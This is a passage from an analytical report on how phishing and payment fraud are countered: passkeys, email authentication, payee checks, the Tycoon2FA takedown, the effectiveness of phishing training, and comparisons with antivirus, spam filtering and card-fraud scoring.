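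Browser makers also removed plug-ins such as Java and Flash, whose flaws had let criminals infect people who merely visited a web page. The criminal toolkits for these attacks declined sharply from 2016, but Russian police arrested the gang behind the leading toolkit that year, so removing the plug-ins does not explain the whole decline.

Phones were more restrictive from the start. They run each app in a sandbox, which keeps it away from other apps' data, and most people install apps from a store that checks them first. In 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of Android phones that installed apps only from its own store, compared with 0.68% of those that also installed apps from elsewhere. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks, so the store's checks probably explain only part of the gap.

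These figures are too incomplete to show how much of the overall decline came from detection and how much from closing routes of infection. However, the AutoRun update cut the infections it targeted by more than half, and most of the computers involved probably already had antivirus software. That reduction is roughly comparable to the three-quarters of infections that up-to-date antivirus software may have prevented. Detection was still necessary for programs that people chose to install, because no change to default settings could block the harmful ones without also blocking useful software.

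### From malicious programs to stolen logins

Malware now makes up a small share of what attackers send by email. Microsoft reports that between April and June 2026, 94% to 96% of malicious payloads, mostly attachments, were designed to steal login details, while 4% to 6% delivered malware. In January, the share designed to steal login details was 89%, according to Microsoft's report on the previous quarter.

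Payloads accounted for 13% of email threats in March, and most of the rest relied on links. If 6% of those payloads carried malware, malware attachments made up less than 1% of all email threats. But a link can also lead to malware, and an attacker with a stolen password can install ransomware later, so the share of damage that involves malware could be much higher.

Better defences against malware probably pushed some attackers towards deceiving people, but the macro figures suggest that attackers first look for the closest substitute. When Microsoft blocked macros, many attackers moved to other ways of delivering malware. The move of company email and files to online services would have encouraged phishing even if antivirus software had never improved, because a stolen password now gives an attacker much of what once required breaking into a computer.

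Some attackers combine the two methods. In a ClickFix attack, the victim sees a fake CAPTCHA (a test to show that a visitor is human) with instructions to copy and run a command that installs malware. Because the victim runs the command, the attacker does not need to exploit a flaw in the browser, which software makers have made difficult.

### Why a passkey does not work on a fake site

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the owner's device or in a password manager, and the website has only the matching public key. Signing in works like this:

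1. When the owner creates the passkey, the device links it to the website's domain, such as bank.example.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the domain it is actually visiting.
4. The owner approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.
5. The device signs the challenge, along with the address of the site, using the private key.
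6. The website checks the signature with the public key and lets the owner in.

Suppose an email takes an account owner to bank-login.example, a perfect copy of their bank's site. The browser finds no passkey for that domain, so the login stops. The fake site cannot request the bank's passkey either, because browsers let a site request only passkeys for its own domain. The owner has nothing to type in or read out over the phone. This protection does not depend on how convincing the email was or whether AI wrote it.

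A one-time code is not tied to the domain in this way. Tycoon2FA and similar services pass everything the victim types to the real website while the victim is still on the fake one. The real site accepts the code and sends back a session cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. The attacker keeps the cookie and can use the account without logging in again.

In 2019 Google published results for several login checks, from research with New York University and the University of California, San Diego:

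| Login check | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A security key is a small device that works on the same principle as a passkey. The text-message figures are probably too high for today, because the study came before subscription services made it easy for attackers to relay a code. Microsoft reports in *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) that multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. Those attacks include automated password guessing, which even a texted code can stop, so the figure is a poor guide to protection against phishing.

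In the summer of 2022, attackers texted links to fake login pages to employees of more than 100 organisations. The results at two of them allow a rough comparison. The attackers got into internal systems at Twilio, a communications company. At Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, three employees entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because every employee had to use a security key.

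### What still gets past a passkey

Many websites that accept passkeys also keep an older way to log in for people who lose their device. IntelFusions' *Phishing service switches off security keys to beat MFA* (2026) describes BigBear 2.0, a service that exploits this. It relays Microsoft's real login page to the victim but adds code that disables the security-key option, so the victim chooses a weaker login method that the attacker can intercept.

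Researchers at the security company CloudSEK got into the service's control panel and found 4,148 session cookies and 474 complete logins that had bypassed multifactor authentication. The records came from 461 organisations. One login can produce several cookies, so the number of accounts was probably well below 4,148. The totals don't show how many victims had a security key. A company can block this method of attack by removing the weaker login options, but it then needs a safe way to help employees who lose their keys.

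Device code phishing does not need a fake site. Services such as Microsoft's let people log in on a television or printer by entering a short code on another device. An attacker requests a code, then persuades the victim to enter it on the genuine Microsoft page. A passkey does not prevent this, because it works normally on the real page and the login then gives access to the attacker's device. Microsoft saw early signs of this method in the first quarter of 2026, when some attackers used a service called EvilTokens. The problem had grown much larger by September, when *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites. Companies that do not need device codes can turn them off.

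Malware on the victim's computer can also copy a session cookie after a legitimate login. Endpoint protection helps against this, as does a newer kind of session that works only on the device where it started.

An attacker may instead get around a passkey by persuading the help desk to reset the account, so passkeys also need a secure replacement procedure. Clorox, the American cleaning-products company, suffered a break-in in 2023 and later sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff gave a caller new login details without checking who was calling, and puts the damage at $380 million.

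*Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used the switch to passkeys as a pretext to take over accounts. The attackers then set up their own way of passing the multifactor check so that they could return, and went through the victims' email and shared files.

Although these other routes remain, a passkey removes the most common one, in which the victim types a password into a fake page. Microsoft still lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant logins among the best safeguards. They do not help when an accountant logs in properly and sends money to the wrong person.

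### What sender authentication can prove

Email's original design let anyone put any address in the "From" line. Three systems now make that harder:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the sending server against this list. However, SPF applies to a return address that the reader normally does not see.
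- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving server checks it with a public key that the signing domain publishes.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of these checks to pass for the domain in the visible "From" line. The owner can ask receiving servers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

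Suppose a fraudster sends an email as accounts@supplier.example from a rented server. The server is not on the supplier's SPF list, and the fraudster cannot produce the supplier's DKIM signature. If the supplier has asked email providers to reject messages that fail these checks, the recipient's provider can discard the email without analysing its text.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, was the 16th most impersonated brand in phishing worldwide when it adopted DMARC in 2016. By the end of 2018 it was 146th, according to the National Cyber Security Centre, but DMARC was only part of the reason, because the centre was also having fake HMRC sites removed much faster. In 2024 Google began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their mail, and the number of unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%. That shows wide adoption of authentication, but phishing may have fallen much less, because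 many of those messages were legitimate newsletters.

Email authentication proves only which domain sent a message, so an attacker can pass it by using their own domain. On 14 and 15 June 2026, an attacker attempting payroll fraud sent fake internal staff updates to more than 107,000 people at nearly 19,000 organisations. Microsoft found that the display name began with the name of the recipient's organisation, while the sending domain was a variation on "poker depot". The message passed its DKIM check because it came from that domain. Many email programs show the display name much more prominently than the address, so a reader could easily miss the mismatch.

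Companies also weaken the checks themselves. To stop losing a supplier's badly configured emails, an administrator may set the filter to accept everything from that domain. In its report on July to September, Microsoft warns that attackers were impersonating familiar business services and that such exceptions exposed companies to the attackers' messages.

### Payment delays, name checks and call-backs

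Payment controls can stop a fraud even after the recipient has believed the email. One of the simplest is a payee-name check. The customer enters a name and account number, and the bank warns them if the account belongs to someone else. The check is well suited to catching invoice fraud because the fraudster's account is usually under a different name from the supplier's.

The large British banks introduced the check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer one since October 2025. SurePay, which sells the Dutch version, reports that the check cut fraud in domestic transfers by 81%. In Britain, however, losses to frauds in which customers made the payment themselves rose 39% in 2021, to £583 million, before falling to about £451 million in 2024. Losses might have been higher without the check, because many kinds of online fraud were growing during the pandemic. The check cannot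 help when the victim expects to pay a stranger, as in a fake investment, or when the fraudster has already explained why the name will not match.

Delaying a payment gives the customer or the bank time to notice a mistake. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money in its 2025 cases, which suggests that stolen funds often remain within reach for a while, but in those cases somebody had already recognised the fraud. The victim of a romance scam may wait three days and still confirm the payment. Delays can also cause serious trouble for someone buying a house.

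Calling a supplier to confirm a change of bank details works only if staff take the number from the company's own records, because the number in the email may be the fraudster's. The call also protects against a cloned voice, since the fraudster cannot answer the real supplier's phone. This check can fail if an attacker changed the stored number earlier, or if a manager lets staff skip the call when a payment is urgent.

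Call-back rules have few measured results, but their cost is easy to estimate. Americans reported 21,442 cases of business email compromise to the FBI in 2024, with an average loss of about $129,000. Five minutes of an employee's time costs $2.88 at the average US wage, so a call-back rule pays for itself if it stops one average fraud in every 45,000 calls. Small firms change few suppliers' details in a year, so the rule would cost them almost nothing.

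### The action against Tycoon2FA

Defenders can also attack the services that phishers rent, such as Tycoon2FA. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says that campaigns using the service reached more than 500,000 organisations a month. SecurityWeek puts the number of known victims at roughly 96,000.

Microsoft linked an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month to the service in the second half of 2025. By June 2026, three months after the seizure of its domains, the number had fallen to 1.2 million, a drop of 92%. That overstates the effect of the seizure, because the decline had begun earlier. The monthly changes that Microsoft published in its two quarterly reports give this pattern:

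| Month | Change from previous month | Volume if February = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | | 151 |
| January 2026 | −54% | 69 |
| February | +44% | 100 |
| March (domains seized) | −15% | 85 |
| April | −22% | 66 |
| May | −74% | 17 |
| June | −20% | 14 |

The fall was about 86% when measured from February, the last full month before the seizure. Microsoft suggests that the January drop was partly seasonal and partly due to an earlier action against RedVDS, which many Tycoon2FA customers used to send their emails.

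CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* is much more pessimistic. Activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March but soon recovered, and the number of accounts that attackers took over did not materially decline. The two sources conflict less than they seem to, because CrowdStrike was describing the first weeks, when Microsoft's figures also show only a modest fall.

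The biggest drop came in May, two months after the seizure, possibly because Tycoon2FA had to leave Cloudflare, whose services had made its pages harder to scan and remove. ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out* reports that Barracuda also saw a decline. A month after the seizure, Barracuda estimated that attacks had fallen by 77% but still exceeded two million a month.

Some of Tycoon2FA's customers and methods moved elsewhere. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) reports more activity from rival services such as Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy, and parts of Tycoon2FA's code in other attacks. It also notes that seizing a domain does not cancel session cookies attackers have already stolen. In August, The Hacker News' *Mirage2FA Surge Hits 4,500 US and EU Companies* (2026) described another service linked to more than 9,000 possible session thefts.

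By the end of June, Microsoft had seen no service of comparable size replace Tycoon2FA. CAPTCHA-gated phishing, which hides the fake login page behind a CAPTCHA to keep out automated scanners, fell from 11.9 million attacks in March to 2.2 million in June. Tycoon2FA hosted 76% of these sites in December, 41% in March and 12% in June. If its share of attacks was similar to its share of sites, attacks through other services also fell by more than 70% between March and June. The seizure alone would not explain that, so attackers may have been losing interest in the method for other reasons.

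Microsoft reports that CAPTCHA-gated phishing recovered between July and September, and that email phishing as a whole rose sharply at the end of the quarter. The recovery could mean that Tycoon2FA was rebuilding or that rivals had taken over its business. In either case, the action seems to have given defenders only months of relief.

Even at its peak, Tycoon2FA accounted for only a tiny share of all phishing email. The fall of 13.9 million messages a month equals about half a percent of the 2.5 billion that Microsoft detected each month in spring 2026. Microsoft had earlier said that the service accounted for 62% of blocked phishing attempts, but it must have been using a much narrower count. Tycoon2FA's messages were still unusually dangerous, because they could defeat the login codes that many companies rely on.

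### Teaching people to recognise phishing

Most large organisations also train their staff to recognise phishing. Usually, the employer sends imitation phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a page of advice. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation in California.

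The hospital randomly divided employees into five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked received training, with a different kind for each group. The training was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

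On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more, as 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake password notice and 30.8% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training made almost no difference for the vacation email, with click rates of 31.0% in the control group and 29.9% to 32.0% in the trained groups.

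The benefit is even smaller in practice because an attacker usually needs only one person to click. Employees clicked on about 12.7% of the emails in the study. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 20 people would have a 93% chance of getting at least one click, assuming each person decided independently. Lowering the rate by 1.7 points would reduce that chance only to 90%. Clicking was also widespread, with 56% of employees doing so at least once over the eight months.

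The result was weak partly because people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests than those who started one but did not finish. More careful people may have been more likely to finish, although Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who completed the reading pages. They also found no link between how recently someone had taken the annual security course and how often they clicked.

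Earlier company studies had similar results. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), one group of employees was shown an optional training page after clicking. In that group, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in an equally large group that was not shown the page. A follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a benefit but attributed it to the regular reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the advice itself. If the reminder is what helps, a short email would be much cheaper than a course.

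These studies measured clicks, and a click does not have to lead to a loss. If the employees who opened the vacation email had logged in only with passkeys, a fake login page would have had no password to collect. Training can also encourage employees to report suspicious emails, which *Phishing in Organizations* found to be a practical way for a large company to detect new campaigns. Only a few of the 20 recipients then have to recognise the email, provided they report it before the others click.

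## Where the comparison with endpoint protection holds and where it fails

Endpoint protection and AI-based phishing defences both must pick out rare attacks from many legitimate files or messages while attackers adapt. They differ most in what they judge and in how much they can do about an attack.

| | Endpoint protection | AI-based defence against phishing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool judges | A program and its behaviour | A request and the identity behind it | Low |
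| Whether an expert can settle what is malicious | Usually, by running the program in isolation | Often only by asking the supposed sender | Low |
| How much of the attack the tool covers | Most of what happens on one device | One channel, or only the payment | Low |
| Whether it can stop or undo the harm | It can block programs and sometimes restore files | It can hold a message or payment, but money already sent may be gone | Partial |
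| Cost of a new variant | Very low | Very low | High |
| Whether attackers can test in advance | Yes, though less easily against behaviour and reputation checks | Yes, though less easily against checks that use private correspondence | High |
| How fast one victim's case protects others | Soon after a security company gets the file | Quickly for bulk email, but after months or years for some investment frauds | Partial |
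| Whether protection comes by default | Yes, on Windows | Yes for most email, much less for calls and private chat | High for email |

### Where the two cases are alike

Attackers can easily disguise a file or reword an email, so defenders in both cases do better to look for things that are harder to replace, such as a domain, a login page or a bank account. The frozen account that saved the Oregon city's $6 million worked much like an antivirus signature. One victim's complaint identified the account, and the bank then recognised it in another victim's payment.

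Sharing such information does not always work so well. British banks and other financial firms shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, their trade association. UK Finance links these records to savings of £4.9 million, or about £5 per record. A test with a large online platform was more encouraging. Shared intelligence raised the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%, though UK Finance does not give the starting rate.

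An attacker can avoid this kind of detection by using a new domain and bank account for each victim. A malware author can avoid signatures in a similar way, by making a new file for one victim, so the comparison holds for this limit.

Using an attack on one customer to protect others works best when someone can quickly confirm that it was an attack. An analyst can run a suspicious file or inspect a fake login page the same day. An investment fraud may look like an ordinary investment until the victim tries to withdraw the money. UK Finance notes that this can take years, so many of the cases that banks recorded in 2025 probably began much earlier. If a model is trained on confirmed cases, examples of these frauds would reach its training data late.

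Default installation may be the most useful similarity, because it protects people who do nothing. Email providers can improve a filter for all their users at once, much as Microsoft switched on antivirus software by default in Windows 8. But many frauds start outside email. UK Finance reports that in 2025, victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which the customer is tricked into sending the money, traced 66% of cases to online sources such as social media, 17% to phone calls and texts, and only 1% to email. Email accounted for 7% of the losses. Victims do not always know where a fraud began, but even a perfect email filter would probably have prevented only a small part of these losses.

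### A request identical to a genuine one

Suppose a fraudster copies a supplier's real notice of new bank details and changes only the account number. The wording is then equally common in genuine and fraudulent notices, so it has a weight of 1 in the earlier formula and leaves the odds of fraud unchanged. A better language model cannot get more evidence from the same words. Ransomware, by contrast, has to contain or download instructions for encrypting files, which an analyst can find.

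The difference is smaller for software with both honest and criminal uses. A help desk and a fraudster can install the same remote-access program, and examining the file will not reveal which of them is using it. This is a special case for endpoint protection, but in business email compromise the request is normally one that a real colleague or supplier might make.

One reply is that an AI system can get evidence from outside the message. It could detect that an invoice has new bank details, find the supplier's contact details in the company's own records, ask the supplier whether the change is genuine, and hold the payment until the supplier answers.

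In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 such changes, 50 of them fraudulent. The check fails for 2% of the frauds because the attacker also controls the supplier's mailbox, and 5% of honest suppliers do not answer in time. The check would stop 49 frauds and delay about 500 genuine payments, or about ten for every fraud stopped. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $123,000. At that average, each delay would have to cost more than $12,000 before the check did more harm than good.

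In this design the model only has to notice that an account number has changed, which is much easier than recognising a lie. The supplier's answer provides most of the protection, as in an ordinary call-back. The AI adds protection by making the check every time, even when a manager is pressing for an urgent payment. The method doesn't work when the supposed sender is the fraudster, as in a romance scam, because the fraudster will confirm the request.

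### A victim who wants to pay

Antivirus software can block ransomware without asking the user, because nobody wants to run ransomware. But bank customers are entitled to send their money where they like, and fraudsters can prepare them for the bank's questions. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment are likely to pay regardless of warnings.

However, a warning from a person can still work. The FBI estimates that contacting 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud saved them about $226 million in 2025, or roughly $60,000 each. One of them was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

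British banks train branch staff to call the police when a customer seems to be a victim of fraud. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came into a branch to pay another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two men in it. UK Finance credits this scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025.

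Branch payments made up only 6% of authorised-fraud losses in 2025, while mobile app payments made up 52%. A bank could use AI in its app to ask customers the questions a good clerk would ask, at any hour. The system would have no information about the van, and a fraudster on the phone could tell the victim what to answer. The bank could also pause the payment and have an employee call, which is probably better for large sums.

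### Money that has already gone

Endpoint protection cannot undo all the damage from an attack either. It may restore encrypted files from saved copies, but it cannot retrieve data that an intruder has already taken.

Recovering a payment depends on speed. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives a recovery rate of 61% for domestic US transfers the FBI handled in 2025, with $507 million of $833 million frozen. Subtracting these amounts from the FBI's totals gives about 52% for international transfers. In one case that August, homebuyers sent more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers contacted the receiving bank without success, but after the FBI asked for a freeze, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there.

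Faster payments leave less time to do this. European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that banks in the euro area have had to settle instant transfers within ten seconds since October 2025. It cites assessments by the European Banking Authority that fraud risk is up to ten times higher for instant transfers than for standard ones. A model can score a payment in ten seconds, but a supplier cannot confirm a new account number that quickly, so a company that wants this confirmation has to get it before sending the payment order.

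Reimbursement can undo the harm to the victim, though the criminal keeps the money. In Britain, where banks must now refund victims of many of these frauds, victims got back 61% of authorised-fraud losses in 2025. In the wider European market, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 (European Banking Authority [EBA], 2025). Banks that must pay for fraud have a stronger reason to hold doubtful transfers.

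### Spam filtering as a rival comparison

Phishing may have more in common with spam than with viruses, since both arrive as messages. In *A Plan for Spam*, Paul Graham (2002) argued that the message was the spammers' weak point, because they could get around any other barrier but still had to deliver their sales pitch.

Graham's filter worked like this:

1. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam emails and about 4,000 legitimate ones.
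2. It gave each word a probability of indicating spam, between 0.01 and 0.99, and counted legitimate uses double to reduce false alarms.
3. For a new email, it selected the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5.
4. It combined these probabilities and treated the email as spam if the result was above 0.9.

The combined probability for *n* words is:

(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ) ÷ (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ))

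Two words with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, for example, combine to give 0.9997. Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than five in 1,000 spam emails and had no false alarms. These results came from one person's mail, but he wanted every user to have a filter trained on their own, partly because spammers would find it harder to tune their messages against many different filters. Email providers now have a similar advantage when they compare a message with a user's past correspondence.

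Graham also estimated that only about 15 in a million recipients responded to spam, so he predicted that if filters lowered this rate further, spam would become unprofitable and spammers would stop sending it.

In January 2004 Bill Gates went further and told the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." CBS News' *Gates* reports that he was relying on proof of the sender's identity, puzzles that would slow down bulk senders, and a charge for unwanted email. The failure of his forecast is therefore weak evidence against content filters like Graham's.

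Spammers did not stop. Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam* put spam at about 60% of email in early 2004, and Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* cites a later Microsoft estimate of 97%. If the two estimates are comparable, the number of spam emails for each legitimate one rose from 1.5 to about 32. Palant's *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006) describes spammers sending from networks of hijacked computers and using random text and images to get past filters like Graham's. Because they were using other people's computers, they could make do with a very low response rate.

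Yet the filters did eventually reduce spam in most inboxes to "a very manageable level", which is how a Microsoft spokesman had defined success in 2004. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. At a 99.9% block rate, about 14 million emails would still get through each day for the 14 billion or so blocked. Google's figures also include only the attacks it knows about.

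Language models seem to have improved these results. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. A filter that already stopped 99.9% of spam could not stop 20% more of the same spam, so the two figures must measure different things. The fall in user reports is more informative because it concerns messages that reached people, although several other new features may have contributed to it.

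If phishing follows the history of spam, attackers will keep sending it in bulk and filters will keep nearly all of it away from users. The high scores in Virus Bulletin's tests fit that forecast well. The comparison is much weaker for business email compromise. Graham expected filters to force spammers to send short, neutral notes with a link, such as "Thought you should check out the following". He thought these would attract too few buyers. A fraudster's opening message, such as "Are you at your desk?", is just as neutral, but it can still be profitable because the real request comes later. Missed frauds also do more damage than missed spam. A spam email that gets through wastes about a second of the reader's time, while a single payment fraud can cost a company more than a year of staff wages.

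### Card-fraud scoring as a rival comparison

Banks have used trained models against card fraud for more than 30 years. These models judge the payment, without knowing what the criminal said to anyone. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* describes how Mellon Bank, an American card issuer, adopted one in about 1993. The bank's old system used fixed rules, such as flagging any account with more than four transactions in a day:

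| | Fixed rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | Up to 1,000 | About 400 |
| Phone calls to cardholders per day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | 1 a week | 4 a day |

About one in 100 of the new system's flags were correct, compared with as few as one in 7,000 before. That would be far too low for a filter that blocked email, but it was good enough here because staff could phone the cardholder, who knew whether the purchase was genuine. HNC, which sold a competing system called Falcon, combined a model that learned from fraud at all its clients with one that learned from the individual cardholder's spending.

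Criminals also find it hard to practise against these systems. A malware author can scan a file privately, but a card thief usually has to try a real payment, which may get the card blocked. Bolton and Hand note in their review of fraud detection that describing the detection methods in detail would help criminals evade them.

British figures show how card fraud has changed over the past decade. The average loss and the share stopped follow from UK Finance's other figures:

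| Fraud on British cards | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | £986 million | £1,333 million |
| Lost | £618 million | £595 million |
| Share of attempted fraud stopped | 61% | 69% |
| Loss per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |
| Cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 |

Criminals committed fraud on twice as many cards but took slightly less money in total, even before adjusting for inflation. Scoring does not account for all of this improvement, because card companies also introduced chips, PINs, encryption and tokenisation (replacing the card number with a substitute). Mammoth Times' *Global card fraud losses at $33 billion* (2026) partly attributes a recent fall in the worldwide fraud rate to these measures. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong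 customer checks.

The improvement is not universal either. FICO's *Card Fraud Losses Hit New High* puts losses across Europe at a record €1.69 billion, though FICO now sells Falcon and so has a commercial interest in concern about fraud. Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* notes that British figures leave out some scams in which the victim approves a card payment, so the true losses are higher.

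Fraud scoring is weaker when the account holder makes the payment. A call to the cardholder exposes a thief with a stolen card, but a deceived customer will confirm that the payment is genuine. The history of card fraud suggests that losses will fall where someone honest can see that something is wrong, and that criminals will move towards payments the victim wants to make.

That is roughly what has happened in Britain. UK Finance separates frauds in which the victim means to pay someone genuine, such as a supplier or their own bank, from those in which the victim means to pay the fraudster, for example for a fake investment. Losses from the first group fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025, while losses from the second rose from £201 million to £437 million. Name checks, warnings and public campaigns probably contributed to the fall, along with transaction scoring.

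Business email compromise in the United States has also partly followed the card pattern. Complaints to the FBI rose by 15% between 2023 and 2025, while the average loss fell by 10%, from about $137,000 to $123,000. Two years is a short period, and more victims of small frauds may have started to report them.

Spam filtering is the better guide to how much bulk phishing people will see, and card fraud to how much money they will lose. The card fraud comparison accounts for attackers who switch to another type of fraud and for customers who approve the payment themselves.

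### What it would mean to counter phishing

If phishing is like spam, countering it means delivering fewer deceptive messages. Providers can measure that reduction fairly easily, but it is a poor indicator of harm when a few messages cause most of the losses.

If phishing is like card fraud, the aim is to reduce losses as a share of the money people move. By that measure, British card security improved by about a third between 2016 and 2025, even though the number of cases doubled. A comparable measure for deception would need to include the attempts that banks stopped. UK Finance's headline figure is that banks prevent 70p of every £1 of attempted fraud, but it covers only payments the customer did not authorise.

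The comparison with antivirus suggests a third aim, which is to make attacks more expensive. Antivirus software never made malware impossible to write, but it forced authors to keep disguising and testing their files. For phishing, the share of emails a filter must block to make an attack unprofitable is:

1 − (cost per email ÷ expected revenue per email without the filter)

The earlier estimates put the cost of an automated spear-phishing email at about nine cents, including the attacker's time. The last row of this table is an invented example in which one email in 10,000 leads to an average business email compromise:

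| Attack | Expected revenue per email | Share to block at 9 cents per email | Share to block at 1 cent per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunschweig's click rate | $0.32 | 72% | 97% |
| The volunteers' click rate | $1.72 | 95% | 99.4% |
| One $123,000 fraud per 10,000 emails | $12.30 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

These shares are somewhat too high because the calculation leaves out the work of turning a reply into money. Still, a filter that caught 95% of tailored emails could make many small frauds unprofitable while large payment frauds continued. The last column shows why spammers could survive heavy filtering once sending cost them almost nothing. Phishers could do the same as AI gets cheaper, but AI reduces the cost of a bank account that can receive stolen money much less. Closing those accounts quickly would therefore impose costs that attackers would find harder to offset.
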